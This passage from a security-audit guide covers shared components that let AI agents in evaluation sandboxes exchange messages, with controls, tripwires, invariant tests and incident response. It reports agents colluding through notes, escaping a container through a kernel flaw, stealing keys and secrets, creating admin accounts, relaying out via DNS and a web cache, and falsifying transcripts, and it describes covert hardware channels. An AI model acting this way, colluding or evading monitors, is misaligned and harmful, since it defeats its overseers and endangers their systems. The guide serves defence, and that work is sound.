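A complete log of writes often takes less storage than people expect. If each record takes 1,000 bytes, the team's 25,000 weekly writes outside the log store need only 25 megabytes. Even the 20 million entries in OpenAI's July cache would have needed about 20 gigabytes. Recording reads takes more storage because workloads usually read far more often than they write. The team could begin by recording directory listings and searches, since agents use these to find each other's messages.

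A tripwire is a decoy that no legitimate workload needs to touch. For example, the team could leave a fake password in the training volume and set an alert for any attempt to log in with it. Using a different fake password in each component would show where the intruder found it. This takes very little effort, although backup programs and security scanners may set off decoys that trigger when opened. An agent that only exchanges notes would never set off a tripwire. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among the detection measures it is adding, but doesn't describe them.

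### The team's choices

The most dangerous findings turn out to be cheap to fix, mainly because the team can remove access that nobody needed:

| Component | Control | Main cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container registry | Restrict outside builds to a test area; release job requests its image by hash | Updating the hash | Outside builds can leave messages in the test area |
| Training volume | Restrict agents to the transcript folder; training jobs stop loading pickle files from the volume | Converting the prepared data to a safer format | Agents can put misleading text in transcripts |
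| Build cache | Separate cache for releases | Up to 200 minutes a month | Outside builds can poison one another |
| Checkpoint bucket | Log every write | Storage | A compromised training job can still replace a checkpoint |
| Package mirror | Refuse invented directory names; hide download counts; one token per run | Setting up the tokens | Agents can signal through their choice of packages |
| Experiment tracker | A trusted job calculates the scores used for release decisions | Some computing time | Agents can leave text in run names and notes |
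| Log store | Restrict searches to staff; warn them that entries may contain text from agents | Some staff lose access | Agents can still write to the people who read the logs |
| Job queue | Keep the morning review | A few minutes a day | A bad job can run before the reviewer arrives |

The team needn't follow the ranking exactly. Hiding the mirror's download counts may take five minutes, so the team has no reason to put it off until all the training data is converted. But the team shouldn't count a string of easy fixes as progress while a stranger's code can still reach the release job.

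### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's partial fix in early July kept the mirror in service. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI blocked the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory the next day and later removed that access entirely, permanently closing the message board. OpenAI doesn't say how the sandboxes now get their packages or how much work was lost because of the change.

The company also required all workloads in this environment to run inside small virtual machines, each with its own operating-system kernel, and initially denied them any outbound network access. Stronger isolation was necessary because on 19 July agents had used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape an Artifactory container and take control of its host machine. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server earlier that month without patching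 a kernel flaw that was already weeks old.

In the longer term, OpenAI plans two layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. The company argues that each security goal needs several independent controls, because agents may find a flaw in any one of them.

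The case for combining controls depends heavily on their being independent. If two controls each stop 90% of attempts and fail for unrelated reasons, only 1% of attempts get past both. But if both rely on the same kernel and an agent breaks it, the second control may add nothing. An auditor should check what each pair of controls has in common before treating them as independent.

The inventory should also include the service that supplies cached copies of internet pages, which high-risk workloads at OpenAI may still use. In May, agents used OpenAI's WebCache service to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for reaching other sites. OpenAI's plan is meant to prevent this kind of outside access, but it doesn't specify whether one workload can see which pages another has caused the new service to store. The same question mattered with Artifactory.

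DNS, the system that turns names such as "example.com" into network addresses, is another shared service that is easy to forget. According to Green, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model in late September after an agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. A lookup can carry text because the requester chooses the name, and DNS servers commonly cache the answers. Removing a package mirror does not close this route.

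OpenAI has also tried to make agents less likely to misbehave. In preliminary tests, the instructions and surrounding software from its Codex coding product reduced attempts to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the earlier rate. This is encouraging, but the test measured attempted break-ins, and the agents that left the first notes in May didn't break into anything. The result therefore doesn't show that agents would now leave fewer notes.

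### Workloads that share hardware

A sceptic could object that removing every shared cache and volume wouldn't really isolate the team's workloads, because they would still run on the same machines. One workload can signal to another by keeping the processor or memory busy, which causes a delay the other can notice. Wrisley and colleagues did this with two processor cores that shared a memory cache. Gligor concedes that designers can't always divide hardware such as the connection between processors and memory among users or programs. If determined agents can always signal to each other, the sceptic might ask why the team should give up a useful package mirror.

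The objection doesn't affect the team's most urgent findings. A processor delay can carry a message to a workload that is listening for one, but it can't put a malicious image into the release job. Only a stored file can do that, so the registry, training volume and build cache still need fixing.

The controls still make sending messages slower and less convenient. Two workloads that signal through hardware generally have to run on the same machine at the same time, whereas any of 1,200 agents could read OpenAI's board days later. Other programs also disturb the signal. Gligor puts the maximum rate of channels through processor scheduling at 5 to 300 bits per second, and considers them much harder to use than a channel through directories. Even 300 bits per second is less than a tenth of what the July board carried.

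The team can also reduce hardware signals by letting workloads run at the same time only if they have the same trust level. This wastes little processor time when many waiting jobs share a level, but if every waiting job has a different level, all processors except one will be idle. Another method, "fuzzy time", makes the clock that programs see slightly random, so that they can't measure short delays accurately. It slowed one VAX computer by 5 to 6%.

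This reply is weaker where even a short message would do harm. At 5 bits per second, a 320-bit password takes about a minute to send. Running only one trust level at a time doesn't meet OpenAI's need, which was to separate two agents at the same level. Controls that make writes visible don't help either, because ordinary logs don't record slow memory accesses.

Closing a visible channel could push agents towards one that nobody can monitor. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a mirror, but only if somebody watches it closely and acts on what they see. OpenAI's staff did not do this with the first board. If two workloads must not exchange even a password, the team should run them on separate machines with no shared services.

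## Responding to an unexplained write and repeating the audit

The team's new controls leave some components writable, so sooner or later somebody will find an entry that nobody can explain. Suppose that, before the team has finished restricting the training volume, the platform engineer finds a text file there called "for-the-next-one", in a folder that no job should be using. It would be natural to delete the file and get on with the day. The engineer should follow a written procedure instead:

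1. Copy the component and its logs before cleaning anything.
2. Identify the workloads that wrote the entry, or could have.
3. List every workload and person that may have read it.
4. Decide whether to stop those workloads.
5. Revoke the credentials those workloads held, and any that appear in the entry.
6. Remove every copy of the entry.
7. Test that the route is closed.

The decision about stopping has a deadline, so it can't wait until somebody has traced every writer and reader.

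### Preserving the evidence

The copy should include file contents, names, timestamps, permissions and empty directories, along with any logs that the system will soon overwrite. The team must store it where no workload can read it, so that it doesn't become another channel for passing messages. The team should also keep it out of future training data.

During the July attack, OpenAI's agents kept files in somebody else's account on an outside storage service. OpenAI preserved files from the account, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and its investigation had turned up the same storage account. This helped the two companies realise they were probably investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files, the connection might have taken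 much longer to find.

Responders also need a tool that can analyse a large copy. Hugging Face had about 17,600 attacker actions to reconstruct. According to InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox*, commercial AI services rejected its attack logs because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. A team that plans to use AI for this work should test it on sample attack logs beforehand.

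### Tracing writers and readers

Because the team's training volume has no log of writes, the engineer has only the file's timestamp, which the writer may have been able to change, and the scheduler's record of which jobs had the volume attached. If 60 agents were running at the time, any of them could have written the file.

The agents' transcripts may help explain the write, but the team should compare them with other records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents did this by running a different command from the one they appeared to run. Such a transcript can mislead a responder even if nobody has edited it afterwards.

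Readers are usually harder to trace than writers because few components log reads. Without read logs, the team should assume that everything that could read the file did. If the file is three days old and 200 new agents attach the volume each day, there are about 600 possible readers, plus any training jobs that ran in that time. The team then has to check what those readers wrote elsewhere, since any of them could have copied the text.

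Some workloads may have read the affected data without ever connecting to the component where the problem began. On 11 July, one of OpenAI's evaluation workloads read four files of results that other agents had taken from Hugging Face's servers and uploaded to a public dataset. A search for workloads that had connected to those servers would have missed this one.

### What the writer leaves behind

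On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator logins. Six days later, another model's agents found leftovers in the openly readable cache, including signing-key material and the means of decrypting it, and used them to regain administrator access.

The later agents didn't need to communicate with the earlier ones, because a file stays readable after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Stopping the original workloads would therefore not have protected the server. Deleting the files would have removed that source of the key, but agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site. Only replacing the key would have made every copy useless. OpenAI could hardly have deleted the files or replaced the key in time, because it hadn't yet detected the theft.

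If the team finds a secret in a shared component, it should revoke the secret before looking for copies. It should also look for copies of any other material that could help a later workload, such as instructions for getting past a control. Copies may be in backups, other caches, job logs or saved agent memory.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders at OpenAI disabled the 311 repositories used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and shut down six groups of containers that models had started. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the main model's family. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

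Agents had also read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. At ten minutes each, replacing all the secrets would take one person 159 hours, or about 20 working days. An operator should therefore know in advance which secrets to replace first. The monitoring tool's credentials should be near the top of the list, because responders depend on the tool to see whether the clean-up is working.

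### Watching or stopping

Responders sometimes let an intruder carry on to learn more. Watching an agent could reveal other message boards and which workloads read them. It also avoids losing days of computing to a false alarm.

The events of 19 July show the risk. The alert came at 12:03. By 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read the 956 secrets. They took control of a host machine at 15:59, and one created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. They were investigating during that time and may not have chosen to watch, but the agents could do the same damage either way.

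Pausing the workload can often preserve the information the team hoped to get by watching it. If the system can suspend a machine without erasing its memory, responders can examine the machine while the agent is inactive. Letting the workload run under observation makes sense only if it can't reach anything valuable, someone who can stop it is watching live, and the team has set a time to stop it regardless.

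The team could agree on its responses in advance:

| What somebody finds | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An odd file with a known writer and an ordinary purpose | Component's owner | Record it and review the permission that week |
| Notes a workload left for itself | Component's owner | Copy the component and look for readers that day |
| Text or a file nobody can explain | On-call engineer | Pause the possible writers unless somebody explains it within 30 minutes |
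| A credential, an unknown administrator account, or a suspicious file the release job would run | On-call engineer | Pause the possible writers and any trusted job that uses the component at once |

The file on the training volume belongs in the third row. The on-call engineer should be able to pause all 60 agents without asking whoever runs the experiment, because the pause would delay that person's work, which gives them a reason to wait. For the same reason, someone without a stake in the deadline should approve the restart. The engineer's authority also has to cover everything that shares the component, whereas OpenAI's decision of 27 June concerned only one evaluation.

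### OpenAI's escalation rules

OpenAI has set new 30-minute limits, one for notifying staff and one for ruling out a false alarm. A severe alert now stops the run unless somebody can show that it is harmless, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

OpenAI is also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. Its list includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, so the May notes would qualify even though the agents didn't exploit a flaw to write them. The procedure covers what employees notice as well as automated alerts, which could have helped the internal team that saw the board in May. OpenAI says it will clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, but it doesn't name the roles.

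If both time limits run in full, an hour passes between the flag and the pause. On 19 July, that would still have stopped the agents before they read the secrets, provided responders knew what to pause. But the alert that day concerned unusual calls to the identity system, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later. The 30-minute pause rule applies to alerts from the monitors that read agents' reasoning, so it might not have covered this one. An operator should apply the same rule to infrastructure alerts and make sure each alert identifies a workload.

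Agents can also do a lot in half an hour. At the average rate of the July board's first three hours, they would post nearly 200 messages. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the delay but would also mean that every false alarm stops real work.

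### METR's call for independent investigations

Removing a note doesn't explain why an agent left it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR responded to the attack by proposing that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. In May 2026, METR had already used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

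METR wants an investigation to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether agents colluded or deceived people. It should then look for the cause, including whether training runs rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would address it. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

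The six-day investigation by Wijk and colleagues fell well short of this, and OpenAI's planned fixes were outside its scope. OpenAI had stopped all use of the main model by 25 July. This was sensible containment, but it meant the investigators couldn't run the model to reproduce the behaviour. An operator can avoid this conflict by keeping a copy of the model that investigators can run on isolated machines.

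METR would be an obvious candidate to carry out such investigations, so it has some interest in the proposal. But companies' own disclosures don't meet the same need. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour that OpenAI published in September, along with six reports of models using leaked keys, uploading data publicly and bypassing network limits. These disclosures are useful, but OpenAI still chooses what to investigate and publish.

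Any such investigation needs private records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and healthcare collect detailed reports of near-misses as well as accidents. Reporting on AI incidents relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The team can't hire METR, but it can keep the transcripts of its 60 agents and check whether an agent with an impossible task wrote "for-the-next-one". If so, fixing the task may prevent another note.

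### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes the system on the days when somebody tested it. Some changes should prompt the team to repeat part of it:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A sandbox can reach a new service | Inventory, matrix and reader tests for that service |
| A credential gains rights, or more workloads share it | Test writes and reads from every workload that holds it |
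| A vendor upgrades a product or changes its defaults | All tests on that product |
| The team starts using a more capable model | All tests on components its agents can reach, including attempts to get around refusals |
| Somebody finds an unexplained write | All tests on that component and on others with a similar route |

The arrival of a more capable model is the easiest of these to miss, because the infrastructure stays the same. The new agents may try a permission within an hour that earlier agents never used. OpenAI already bases one safeguard on capability. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it requires monitoring of reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. For the stronger Astra class, the requirement extends to every use of the model with tools. An operator could use similar thresholds to decide when to repeat an audit.

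The team should also repeat the audit on a fixed date, perhaps once a year. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. Each change might seem too minor to trigger a new audit.

### Testing invariants continuously

An invariant is a statement that should remain true however the system changes, such as "no evaluation workload can read what another wrote". Once the team has stated one, a program can test it every day:

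1. Start two test workloads with the same credentials and network access as real evaluations.
2. Have one attempt every known kind of write, using a new random marker each time.
3. Have the other try every known way of reading those markers.
4. Alert a named person if it finds one, or if the test fails to run.

If eight components each had five ways to write and four ways to read, there would be 160 combinations. At five seconds each, testing them all would take about 13 minutes.

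This invariant would fail on the team's package mirror. Even after the fixes, one agent can signal to another by choosing which packages to download, because the other can see the result. The team could stop sharing the mirror or adopt the weaker invariant "no evaluation workload can read text that another chose". It shouldn't keep the stronger invariant and ignore the daily alert, because staff would soon ignore other alerts too.

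The program also needs a component where the test is supposed to find the marker, such as a small folder that both test workloads can use. If the test doesn't find the marker there, the test is broken. Without this check, a test workload's failure to start could look like proof of isolation.

A fixed program tries only the operations that somebody thought to include. OpenAI recommends that organisations also use their own AI agents to keep trying to break important invariants, and is developing tools to do this in its research environments. An agent might discover an unexpected way to write, as OpenAI's agents did with directories. But a testing agent is an untrusted workload, so the team should run it on a separate copy of the system and delete that copy afterwards.

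### What NIST asks for

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers much of this work under four headings. NIST groups its recommended controls into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a failure could do:

| Control | What the organisation has to do | Step of the audit | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-8, system component inventory | Keep an accurate inventory and update it regularly | Listing writable components | All |
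| SC-4, information in shared system resources | Prevent unauthorised and unintended transfers through shared resources | Testing who can write and read, then choosing controls | Moderate and high |
| SC-31, covert channel analysis | Look for possible covert channels and estimate their maximum capacity | Building the matrix and measuring capacity | None |
| AU-6, audit record review, analysis and reporting | Review logs at a chosen interval and report findings to named roles | Testing whether anyone reviews the writes | All |

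An organisation can meet even the high baseline without searching for covert channels, because none of the baselines includes SC-31. NIST's notes on SC-4 also exclude covert channels from that control. An organisation could therefore argue that neither the baseline nor SC-4 covers signals such as job A's choice of downloads.

The other controls leave a lot to the organisation's judgement. Under CM-8, the organisation decides how detailed the inventory should be, so a single entry for a server with hundreds of writable repositories could pass. Under AU-6, it chooses how often to review the logs and what counts as unusual. An auditor who receives a certificate of compliance should ask for those choices and compare them with the test results.

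### How audits go wrong

Some failures leave signs that a later auditor can look for:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The team closed a route but not its equivalent | The retest repeats only the request that worked before |
| The inventory has no real owners | An entry names a department or a former employee, and nobody answers questions about it |
| The auditor ran tests under their own privileges | The logs show the auditor's account, or an address outside the sandbox |
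| Nobody has the job of reading an alert | It goes to a shared mailbox, and no one can produce a recent reply |
| The clean-up missed copies | A search of backups and other caches still finds the entry |

OpenAI's rebuilt server, for example, left an equivalent route open. On 6 July, agents made three requests to outside addresses through it, and the server rejected them all. An auditor who repeated only those requests that afternoon would have reported that the route was closed. About 35 hours after the rejections, agents reached the internet through the same server by another method.

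Testing from the auditor's own account or machine can produce false findings and miss real ones. An administrator may be able to write to a folder that agents can't. More seriously, a filter may block the auditor's laptop from a service that the sandbox can reach. The log entry for each test write should therefore show the workload's credential and address, and the auditor should keep that entry with the result.

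For alerts, the auditor can pick one from the previous month and ask who received it, what they decided and whom they told. Somebody at OpenAI read the June alert, so an auditor who asked only who received it would have found nothing wrong.
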